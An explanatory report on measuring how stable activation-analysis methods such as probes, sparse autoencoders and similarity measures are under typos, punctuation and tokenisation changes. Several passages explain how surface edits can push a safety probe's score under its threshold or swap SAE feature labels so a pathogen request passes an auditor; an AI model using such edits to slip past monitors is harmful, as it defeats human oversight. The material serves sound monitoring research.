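# Testing whether activation-analysis methods hold steady under small changes to the prompt

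## Activations, prompts and the tools used to compare them

A language model computes many numbers, called activations, between taking in a prompt and producing the first word of its answer. Researchers analyze activations to work out what the model represents, how similarly it represents two prompts, or whether a request is harmful. Activations depend on the prompt's exact characters as well as its meaning, so the results can change when the same question is typed slightly differently.

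Few people would say that the prompt "Hello how are you?" changes meaning when its question mark is removed. But models process text as tokens, and the edit changes those. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, count five tokens in the full version, one for each word and one for the question mark. Without the question mark there are four. Many methods look only at the last token of a prompt, so they would compare the activations for "?" with those for "you", and any difference they report may have nothing to do with what the prompts mean. A surface edit is a change in punctuation, spelling, spacing, wording or tokenisation that leaves the meaning intact. A method is stable to the extent that its output stays the same under surface edits.

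### From characters to tokens

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of strings, each with an integer ID. The model receives only the IDs, not the characters. It uses each ID to look up a row in its embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per vocabulary entry (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*).

Most tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through the string "aaabdaaabac". The algorithm first replaces the most common pair, "aa", with a new symbol Z, giving "ZabdZabac". It then replaces "ab" with Y, giving "ZYdZYac", and "ZY" with X, giving "XdXac". The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, and the vocabulary has grown from four entries to seven. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has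 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually become single tokens, while rare strings are split into several.

Before any merging, most tokenisers split the text by rule, and no merge may cross a split. Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, set out the rules that the open-weight models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use. These rules group a run of letters with the space before it, and a run of punctuation with any line breaks after it. A question mark is therefore always separate from the word before it. If the user presses Enter after a final question mark, the question mark and the line break go into the merging step as one piece, and the prompt no longer ends in a plain question mark token. The last token is then the combination of the two if the vocabulary has an entry for it, and a line break otherwise.

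Spaces have similar effects. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, give GPT-2's tokens for the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The last ID is 262, which stands for "the" with its leading space. A space at the end of the prompt, usually invisible on screen, adds a final token with ID 220, which stands for a single space. A space at the start can change the first token. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2* lists the IDs 15496 and 995 for "Hello world", but 18435 and 995 when a space precedes "Hello", so the model looks up a different row of its embedding table for that word.

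A typo can split a word into more tokens. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". The prompt now contains an unrelated token, "you", and every later token moves one place to the right. The same typo may not split the word in another model. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser built from web pages, where people often type "teh", is more likely to have a single token for it than one built from carefully edited text.

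An experimenter can change a prompt's tokens without changing its characters, because several token sequences can spell the same string. For example, the experimenter can bypass the tokeniser's usual choice and feed the model "young" as "y" and "oung".

### What a layer adds

After the lookup each token has a vector, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector for each token is its residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of layer k as two additions, where H stands for the vectors of all the tokens together:

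H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so at any point the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs added so far.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In the GPT-2 model that Ladner and Althoff examine, each activation has 768 numbers. A five-token prompt produces 160 activations in a model with 32 layers, and an analyst has to decide which to use. A method's readout position is the token, or set of tokens, whose activations it uses.

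In GPT-type models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Removing the final question mark in the opening example therefore cannot affect the activations for "Hello how are you". The activation for "you" is the same in both versions, apart from rounding in the arithmetic, and the reading changes only because the method takes it from a different token. If the second word contains a typo, however, every later token can draw on the altered word. The model's own computation has then changed, and a method that detects this is not necessarily at fault.

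Chat models wrap the prompt in a template, with a marker at the end of the user's turn. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) takes its single-token readings at that marker. The marker is the same token whether or not the user typed a question mark, but its activation still depends, through attention, on the tokens just before it. The paper also considers wider readout positions, such as an average over the last 16 tokens or a pooled reading of the whole user turn. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the chat template and strips final question marks and full stops before extracting activations, which removes differences in final punctuation but not other small edits to the prompt.

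### What the methods take in and return

Cosine similarity takes in two activations, a and b, and returns one number for how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling a to (6, 8) leaves the result at 0.96, since the measure does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The value ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

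Cosine similarities near 1 are easy to misread. Turns of 10° and 30° correspond to cosines of 0.985 and 0.866, which look close, so David and colleagues prefer to report angles. When a vector of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), which is about three times as far for the 30° turn as for the 10° turn.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some property of the prompt, such as whether the request is malicious. To build one, researchers run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · x + b, where x is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If an edit to the prompt changes x to x′, the score changes by w · (x′ − x). A small movement along w may therefore push the score over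 the classification threshold even though a larger movement at right angles to w would leave the score unchanged.

Principal component analysis takes a set of activations, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A few of these directions, called principal components, span a subspace, which is a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Subspace methods return either an activation's coordinates within the subspace or a measure of how closely the subspaces from two sets of prompts are aligned.

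Trajectory methods take the activations at the readout position from the first layer to the last and return a path or a summary of its shape. To plot the paths of many prompts together, Liu and colleagues stack the final-token vectors of N prompts at L layers into a table of N × L rows and find the principal components of the whole table. This gives every prompt at every layer a position in the same few coordinates.

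A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in one activation h and returns a short list of active features. It is a separate network, which researchers train alongside the model, and it works in two steps:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The list f has many more entries than h, but the function φ and the training objective keep nearly all of them at zero. The second step uses the few nonzero entries to rebuild an approximation ĥ of the original activation. An automatic procedure then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, so an analyst sees a few phrases instead of hundreds of numbers.

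Causal tracing intervenes in the model's computation. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with a known answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" for "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the prompt again with the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" scrambled, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Further runs use the same scrambled embeddings but restore one saved activation at a time. The resulting map shows how much restoring the activation at each token and layer recovers the probability of "Paris".

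Verbal descriptions use a language model to put an activation into words. One technique, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a new prompt and has the model continue the text. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the activation in place of X. If the activation encodes a word's identity, the model should produce that word. The output is ordinary text and may depend on the wording of the new prompt as well as on the activation.

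### Counting a probe's errors

Suppose a probe scores nine prompts. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. If the operator flags everything above 0.5, the probe catches three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero, but it also lowers the TPR to 50%. A threshold together with its TPR and FPR is called an operating point.

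The AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, summarizes the probe's performance over all thresholds. A simpler way to compute it is to pair every harmful prompt with every harmless one and find the fraction of pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here. The harmful prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher in all five of their pairs, the one at 0.6 in four and the one at 0.3 in three, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

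If a typo lowers one harmful prompt's score from 0.6 to 0.45, that prompt still scores higher than the same four harmless prompts, so the AUC remains 0.85. But the probe misses it at the threshold of 0.5, and the TPR drops from 75% to 50%. The AUC can therefore stay the same while a monitor gets much worse at the threshold its operator uses. For this reason, researchers who study monitoring often report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, commonly 1%. Measuring that takes far more than five harmless prompts, because with five the FPR can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

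### Who relies on the readings

An unstable reading can lead a researcher to a false finding. If the harmful prompts in a dataset mostly end in full stops and the harmless ones in question marks, a difference between their last-token activations may look like a representation of danger when it largely reflects punctuation. The risk is more direct for an auditor who inspects a model through labelled features. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a slight paraphrase of a request about cultivating a pathogen changes the dominant features to ones about workplace culture, and an auditor who goes by the labels lets the request through. Runtime monitors can tolerate the least error, because the system acts on the score before anyone looks at the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes went from a diagnostic technique to active safety monitors, partly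 because they reuse activations the model has already computed and so need little extra compute. If an edit pushes a score under the threshold, the monitor misses an attack, and if it pushes one over, an ordinary user with a badly typed question may get a refusal.

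## Defining stability and putting a number on it

The definition of stability used so far matches that of Liu and colleagues, who ask that outputs such as principal directions or the distances between prompts stay consistent under small edits that keep the meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the word more broadly. There, a finding is stable if it survives changes in anything that ought not to matter, including the random seed and the method's settings as well as the wording of the input. The narrower definition is enough for surface edits, but the researcher has to hold the seed and settings fixed while varying the prompt, or their effects will be mixed with those of the edits.

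### A formula for the change

To turn the definition into a number, let M be the measurement, meaning the whole procedure from the choice of layer and readout position to the final output. T is a set of edits, t(x) is the prompt x after edit t, and d is a distance between two outputs. For one prompt:

average change = (1/|T|) Σₜ d(M(x), M(t(x)))

worst change = maxₜ d(M(x), M(t(x)))

Here |T| is the number of edits. Both figures are zero if none of the edits change the output, and averaging either one over many prompts gives a figure for the method.

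Suppose a probe gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.62, and five edited versions get 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.41. The changes are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.21, so the average change is 0.05 and the worst is 0.21. A monitor that flags scores above 0.5 would miss the fifth version, even though the average change is small. Ordinary users make typos more or less at random, so the average describes what happens to them, but the worst change matters more against an attacker, who keeps trying edits until one works.

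The worst change can only grow as a tester adds edits, so two methods must be compared using the same T. The tester may also miss an edit that causes a worse change. Ladner and Althoff therefore combine a search for damaging synonyms with a formal verifier, a program that proves a bound for every input in a region around the prompt. Some tasks have prompts so simple that there is little to edit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) skips paraphrasing for this reason in a task on matching verbs to singular or plural nouns.

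The distance must be scaled before it can be compared across layers. In a small Llama model, Liu and colleagues found that activations grow about a hundredfold in length from the first layer to the last, so a distance of 5 between two vectors is large in the early layers and negligible in the later ones. Dividing by the typical distance between unrelated prompts at the same layer corrects for this.

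Some measurements also give different outputs when run twice on the same prompt. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) study tools that use random sampling to score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and run each tool 50 times per input. Linear probes do not need reruns, but verbal descriptions sampled at random from a language model do, and a change no larger than the spread between reruns means little. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) adds one token to the end of each of ten prompts and reports the overlap between the word weights before and after, which is 0.62 for an OpenAI GPT model, 0.45 for LLaMA and 0.44 for Claude. It also reports the variance over ten reruns, but in different units from the overlap, so a reader cannot subtract the rerun noise from the effect of the added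 token.

### The answer, the activations and the conclusion

An edit can change the model's answer, its activations or the conclusion a researcher draws from them, and these do not always change together. Deleting a final question mark can flip the output of a last-token probe even if the answer and the remaining activations stay the same. A typo in the middle of the prompt can also change the activations at later tokens. If the probe's output flips but the model's answer stays the same, the probe depends on something that made no difference to the answer. If the answer also changes, for example from helping to refusing, the flipped output may correctly reflect a change in the model's computation.

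Random sampling can confuse this comparison, because a model that draws each token from a probability distribution may answer an identical prompt differently the next time. Experimenters can avoid this by having the model always choose the most probable next token.

A conclusion can also change when the prompts and activations do not. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) use the term "representational stability" for this case in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a linear probe on activations from sixteen open models to separate true statements from everything else, then changed which statements counted as true and retrained it. For example, "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is about invented places and is neither true nor false. The original labels grouped it with the untrue statements, and the new labels grouped it with the true ones.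 The researchers compared the old and new weight vectors and counted how many true statements the retrained probe no longer classified as true. Relabelling the invented statements flipped up to 40% of truth judgments, with the worst results on word definitions, while relabelling statements from well-known fiction flipped at most 8.2%. The wording of the prompts stayed the same, so these figures don't measure the effect of typos or question marks. A probe whose boundary barely moves under new labels could still misjudge misspelt prompts.

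### What to compare

A researcher can compare a method's outputs at several stages, from the raw activation to the claim in the published paper, and each stage needs its own distance measure.

| Output | A suitable distance |
|---|---|
| Activation vector | Angle between the two vectors |
| Score | Absolute difference |
| Ranking of prompts or features | One minus the rank correlation, or the share of the top k that drops out |
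| Decision at a threshold | 1 if the decision flips and 0 if not, so that the average is the flip rate |
| Published conclusion | Whether the claim still passes the test that supported it |

One of these can hold while another fails. In the AUC example, the typo that lowered a score from 0.6 to 0.45 left the ranking intact but flipped a decision. Conversely, if three prompts score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 and an edit changes the scores to 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, the ranking reverses but every decision at a threshold of 0.5 holds. A published conclusion can be even less stable. If a paper reports that layer 14 beats layer 15 because their AUCs are 0.91 and 0.90, an edit that swaps the two AUCs overturns the finding, even though hardly any prompt crosses the decision threshold.

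Averages tend to be more stable than the individual readings behind them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, show this for the scores used to judge SAE feature labels. One such score, detection, measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to guess which passages activate the feature. On the small model Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when the team redrew the example passages at random, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as little as two random sets of ten would, which for some 250 features is 0.4 features on average. The team varied the evaluation rather than the prompts, but the same can happen when prompts vary. Flagging particular prompts requires stable readings for those prompts, which a stable average does not guarantee.

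### Stability without discrimination

A program that returns 0.5 for every prompt is perfectly stable but useless. Ladner and Althoff describe a less obvious case, in which a replacement network (an SAE or a similar stand-in for part of the model) has such large built-in constants on a few safe-sounding features that they are active on every input. The active features before and after any edit then overlap completely, and the auditor sees the same reassuring labels for a cake recipe and for a request about growing a pathogen.

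To fix this, they also test the network's accuracy. For an SAE, each coordinate of the rebuilt activation ĥ must be within a small margin δ of the same coordinate of the true activation h, for both the original and edited prompts. A network with a constant output fails this test if two of the true activations differ by more than 2δ in at least one coordinate.

Most methods do not rebuild anything, so they need a different check. Discrimination is how well a method's output separates prompts that differ in meaning. One way to combine it with stability is a ratio:

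ratio = average distance between same-meaning prompts / average distance between different-meaning prompts

A low ratio is good. A ratio of 1 means that rewording a question changes the output as much as asking a different question does. For a program that always gives the same output, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

Suppose method A's outputs are 0.10 apart on average for prompts with the same meaning and 0.12 apart for prompts with different meanings. For method B, the distances are 0.30 and 0.90. B's output moves three times as far as A's when only the wording changes, so a comparison on stability alone would favour A. But the ratio of same-meaning distance to different-meaning distance is 0.83 for A and 0.33 for B. A gives nearly the same output for every prompt, while B's output depends mostly on the meaning.

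An average can still hide a large change caused by a single edit. B's figure of 0.30 could come from nine edits that each move the output by 0.10 and one that moves it by 2.10, much further than the typical distance to a different question. An AUC over pairs is the fraction of comparisons in which a different-meaning pair lies further apart than a same-meaning pair, so it is less sensitive to how extreme that one distance is.

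The ratio also depends on the choice of different-meaning prompts. Almost any method can separate "How do I kill a Python process?" from a request for a poem about autumn. "How do I kill a python?" is a harder test because it shares most of its words and its punctuation with the first question. If the different-meaning prompts also differ in length or final punctuation, the method may get a good ratio by detecting those differences instead of the change in meaning.

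Barez and colleagues propose a consistency score for paraphrases that needs a similar safeguard. They replace the activations of some component of the model with reference values and measure the effect s on the model's behaviour. Over the paraphrases of one prompt, the score is:

consistency = 1 − (variance of s) / (average of s²)

Effects of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.0067 and an average square of 0.2567, so their consistency score is 0.97. A component with the same effect on every prompt, relevant or not, scores 1. Barez and colleagues address this with a separate measure, specificity, which compares the effect on the behaviour of interest with the effects on other behaviours. The consistency score can also be too low. Effects of 0.02, 0 and −0.02 average to zero, so they score 0 even though they differ very little.

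### Reliability as a share of variance

For a numerical score, stability and discrimination fit into one formula:

reliability = prompt variance / (prompt variance + wording variance)

Prompt variance is how much the scores differ from one prompt to another, and wording variance is how much they differ between versions of the same prompt. Reliability is the prompt variance divided by the sum of the two. If the prompt variance is 4 and the wording variance is 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. Statisticians call this ratio an intraclass correlation. Van der Ben and colleagues count values of 0.75 and above as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor.

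Averaging the score over four wordings reduces the wording variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the reliability to 4/4.25, or 0.94. The model has to process four prompts instead of one, and the calculation assumes that the wordings affect the score independently. If half of the wording variance comes from something that all four versions share, such as a missing question mark, averaging does not reduce that half. The reliability is then 4/(4 + 0.5 + 0.125), or 0.86.

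Estimating the prompt variance requires a small correction. If a researcher averages four wordings of each prompt, the averages will have a variance of about 4.25, because some wording noise remains in them, and the researcher has to subtract the leftover 0.25. This subtraction can give a negative result when a method hardly separates the prompts. Van der Ben and colleagues report a reliability of −0.021 for their simulation score, in which a language model uses a feature's label to predict the feature's activation on each token. They describe the result as worse than chance, but the 95% interval runs from −0.073 to 0.036, so the reliability is hard to distinguish from zero.

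That figure is for new random draws of the example passages. When the team reworded the feature labels instead, the reliability of the same score on the same model was 0.86. A reliability figure therefore needs to come with the source of variation and the set of prompts it refers to. The reliability of the probe from the first example falls to 0.50 on a narrower set of prompts, with a prompt variance of 1 instead of 4, even though edits move its scores no more than before.

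A method can have high reliability without measuring the right thing. For example, a probe that mostly responded to prompt length would score high, because length varies a lot between prompts and typos barely change it.

### Pairing and resampling

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether deleting the question mark lowers a probe's average score. The researcher could compare 100 prompts that have question marks with 100 different prompts that don't. With the same variances as before, each score has a total variance of 5, so the estimated difference has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of √(5/100 + 5/100), or 0.32. In a paired design, the researcher instead scores the same 100 prompts in both forms and subtracts one score from the other. This cancels the variance between prompts, leaving only the wording variance of 1 from each version and a standard error of √(2/100), or 0.14.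 Without pairing, the researcher would need 500 prompts in each group to get the same standard error.

Researchers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from their own data, with replacement, and seeing how much the result varies. When each prompt has several versions, they should draw whole prompts and keep all the versions of each one together, because scores from the same prompt are not independent. Suppose there are 50 prompts with 20 versions each, and the scores have a variance of 4 between prompts and 1 between versions of the same prompt. The standard error of the average score is √((4 + 1/20)/50), or 0.28. Drawing the 1,000 scores one by one would give √(5/1000), or 0.07, and a confidence interval four times too narrow. Increasing the number of versions to 40 per prompt leaves the standard error at 0.28, whereas doubling the number of prompts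 to 100 reduces it to 0.20.

### When the model's own answer changes

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers before they found it in language models. A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it matters to the classifier's label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that would alter its map as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small amount or changing the predicted label. They tested three common methods on 512 photographs and found changes too small to see that greatly shifted the highlighted regions. In the same year Kindermans and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it out. The network's outputs were identical, but several methods produced different maps. *Perturbing Inputs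 for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) applied the idea to text, with an algorithm that makes small edits to a sentence to change its explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed what Conti and colleagues describe as the first formal stability metric for explanations of individual predictions. It measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Agarwal and colleagues objected that this assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. Their alternatives divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation or output, so that a method isn't penalized just for reflecting a change in the model's behavior. These ratios become very large when the representation or output barely changes, so in practice the denominator needs a minimum value.

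Ladner and Althoff also accept that a changed reading can be correct. In their experiments on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. They expect only a robust model to keep the same dominant features. If the model treats the edited sentence differently, a reading that stays the same is wrong. On this view, a fair test uses only edits that preserve the model's behaviour, as Ghorbani and colleagues did by keeping the label fixed.

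Restricting the test to edits that preserve the model's behaviour would be a mistake for a monitor that detects harmful requests. The operator cares about what the user is asking for, and a typo does not change that. If a misspelling gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, the monitor is needed even more, but the restricted test would leave that case out. It is also harder to define "the same answer" for a chat model than for an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, because two chat replies can differ in every sentence and still give the same advice.

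The right test depends on what the reading is meant to measure. If it measures something about the prompt, every surface edit should count. If it measures the model's internal state, the researcher should report edits that change the model's answer separately from those that don't. Suppose a probe's decision flips on 38 of 200 edits (19%). The model's answer stays the same for 160 of the edits, and the probe flips on 8 of those (5%). The answer changes for the other 40, and the probe flips on 30 of those (75%). A researcher studying the model could be satisfied with this probe, because most of its flips occur when the model's answer changes. But an operator using it to catch harmful requests would have a monitor whose verdict changes on 19% of edits.

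## Writing the altered prompts and checking that meaning is kept

To use the stability formulas, a researcher needs a set of edits and evidence that each edited prompt keeps the original meaning. Both require care, because a one-letter typo can turn "sofa" into "soda", and a space at the end of a prompt can change what the model predicts next.

### Eleven kinds of edit

The table below starts with changes to a single mark and ends with larger ones, such as a rewritten sentence. The last two rows keep the user's text and change either the template around it or the way it splits into tokens. The three columns on the right show the properties that determine which activations a researcher can compare. Their entries are for prompts with no chat template, unless the edit adds one.

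| Edit | Example | Token count | Last token | Position of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | "Is it late?" → "Is it late" | Falls by one | Changes | No later tokens |
| Inner punctuation | "Well, is it?" → "Well is it?" | Falls by one | Same | Shifts by one |
| Capitals | "Is Rome old?" → "is Rome old?" | Usually the same | Same | Usually the same |
| Spacing | Two spaces between words | Rises by one | Same, unless the space is at the end | Shifts by one |
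| Typo | "weather" → "waether" | Usually rises | Same, unless the typo is in the last word | Usually shifts |
| Synonym | "begin" → "start" | Usually the same | Same, unless it replaces the last word | Usually the same |
| Number format | "$5" → "5 dollars" | Often the same | Changes if the number comes last | Often the same |
| Word order | "Can I go today?" → "Today can I go?" | Usually the same | Same here | Changes for the words that move |
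| Paraphrase | "How old is the Sun?" → "What is the Sun's age?" | Any change | Often the same | No one-to-one match |
| Prompt template | "Question:" in front, "Answer:" behind | Rises | Changes | Shifts for the whole prompt |
| Different tokens for the same text | "cat" as "c" and "at" | Usually rises | Changes if the last word splits differently | Shifts |

A researcher can compare two prompts token by token if the edit leaves the number of tokens and their positions unchanged, as most one-word synonyms do. If the edit deletes a comma before the tenth token, that token becomes the ninth, and a script that matches tokens by position will compare unrelated words. A paraphrase doesn't match the original token by token, so the researcher can only use readings from the end of the prompt or averages over many tokens. With a chat template, every version ends in the same marker, so the researcher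 can take the end reading at the same token each time.

Researchers can mean very different things by "typos". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much small edits lower the accuracy of language models on standard benchmarks. Its default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, with a further 50% chance for each character, which is far more than ordinary typing errors would produce. Its padding edit adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the text. Over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the quotation marks cut the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, while the spaces only cut it to 39.9%. Applying two edits in a row lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the edits mattered. It is therefore best to test edits one at a time before combining them, and to report how many characters and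 tokens each one changes.

### Prompts that end inside a token

The tokeniser splits the prompt before any continuation exists, so the end of the prompt always becomes a boundary between tokens. In the complete text, the tokeniser might have merged characters across that point. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, show what happens in Llama 3.2 1B when a prompt stops at "natural language processin":

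1. In ordinary text, the tokeniser turns "processing" into one token.
2. For the shortened prompt, it produces "process" and "in" instead.
3. The obvious next token is "g". But the model hardly ever saw "process", "in" and "g" in a row during training, because the tokeniser always wrote that word as one token.
4. The model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

The whole string has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ with the standard tokens and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the forced break, about 30 million times lower. A space at the end of an English prompt causes the same problem. Most words have a token that includes the space before them, so a final space is the first part of a token the model would normally produce whole. Adding that space changes the model's prediction as well as the last token. English prompts that end in a complete word with no space after it are generally safe.

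Code is harder to alter because its punctuation often ends in the middle of a token. Xu and colleagues found that this happens with 68% of punctuation marks in Python under the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 tokenisers. In the line "def main():" the last three characters are a single token, so deleting the colon replaces that token instead of removing it, and the model may then fail to supply the missing colon. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. The team asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower when that start ended inside a token than when it was cut back to the nearest token boundary.

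A researcher can check for this problem by tokenising the prompt with its expected continuation:

tokens(prompt) + tokens(continuation) = tokens(prompt + continuation)

The plus sign joins two lists of tokens on the left and two strings on the right. If the two sides differ, a token may cross the end of the prompt. Cutting the prompt back to the start of that token solves the problem, but the researcher must do the same to every version in the comparison.

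### The same text in different tokens

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word "revolution" to show how many ways a tokeniser can split a string. Their example vocabulary has the 26 letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokeniser normally keeps "revolution" as a single token, but it could also split the word into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into ten separate letters. There are nine possibilities in all. One is the whole word, and the other eight come from using either the longer token or separate letters for each of "re", "ol" and "ution". The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the text.

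Picking each token with equal probability can make some splits of a string more likely than others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, instead give every split the same chance. They treat each position in the string as a point and each token as a step to a later point, so every path from start to end is a valid split. They choose each step with a probability proportional to the number of paths that remain after it. Of the nine paths through "revolution", one is the whole word, four start with "re" and four start with "r", so the probabilities for the first step are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. Choosing equally among the three would select the whole word a third of the time. Steger and colleagues found a related bias in a popular method that repeatedly splits a randomly chosen token in two.

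*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three chat models cope with token splits they never saw in training, using 20 English benchmarks. Given random splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With one token per character, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. In later work, Ghosh and Jyothi tested random splits in 27 languages and found an average loss of 23.8% for the same Llama model, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Steger and colleagues report a 29.8% drop for a Llama model with about a billion parameters on tasks that involve the letters inside words. The good English results therefore don't guarantee that a smaller model, or the same model in another language, will behave the same way.

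Splitting the same text into different tokens can also improve a model's answer. The Llama 3.1 tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. If a probe's output changes along with the answer, the change is not necessarily an error in the probe.

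Zheng and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two words was misspelt, when one had a real misspelling and the other was spelt correctly but split into unusual tokens. The chat version was right 55.8% of the time and the version without chat training 48.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Both versions repeated words with unusual tokens correctly more than 90% of the time. The models could therefore recognise these words but couldn't reliably distinguish an unusual split from a typo.

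For a split word, the researcher also has to choose which piece's activation to read. Each piece can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last piece can draw on the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that in the early layers, attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces and the MLP combines it with the embedding of the current piece. The paper measures success by comparing the result with the activation for the same word as a single token. The model could represent the word in a different form that works just as well, so a poor match does not prove that it has failed to represent the word.

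*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tests prompts split into one token per character. At the best layer, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the standard tokens can be identified from the activations, depending on the model and the dataset. A comparison at the very first layers will mostly detect the split itself, because the model has not yet recombined the characters into words.

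### Checking that the meaning is the same

A different split needs no meaning check, because the text is unchanged. For all other edits, the most direct check is to ask people. Romanou and colleagues did this for the four edits they considered riskiest: typos, deleting common words such as "of", joining words and splitting words. Three experts judged 35 pairs for each edit on each of six benchmarks, 840 pairs in all. They decided whether the edit had changed or removed anything needed to reach the original correct answer. If it had, they recorded whether the problem involved logic words, mathematical symbols or scientific terms.

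Human review is slow and expensive, so the team then gave GPT-5 the same instructions and 2,400 pairs. GPT-5 judged that all but five of the edits (99.8%) preserved the necessary information. The failures included splitting the phrase "greater than" and deleting words such as "of" or "to" that relate two quantities. GPT-5's judgments matched the human ones 94% of the time, but the 99.8% figure may still be too high. The experts agreed with each other on only 89% of judgments. They could disagree only when at least one of them saw a problem, so at least one expert must have flagged a problem in roughly a tenth of the pairs or more.

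Where possible, researchers should avoid having the same model write the edits and judge them. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write and to judge their paraphrases, but they also had three people rate the paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. With so few low scores, it's hard to tell a careful rater from one who approves everything, so the team mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the total. This precaution takes little effort and works for both human and machine judges.

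An entailment model is a classifier that takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second. A researcher can run it in both directions to catch details that a paraphrase has added or dropped. For example, "I bought a red sofa" implies "I bought a sofa", but not the reverse, so the two are not equivalent. Entailment models learn mostly from clean statements, however, so they are less suitable for questions and text with typos.

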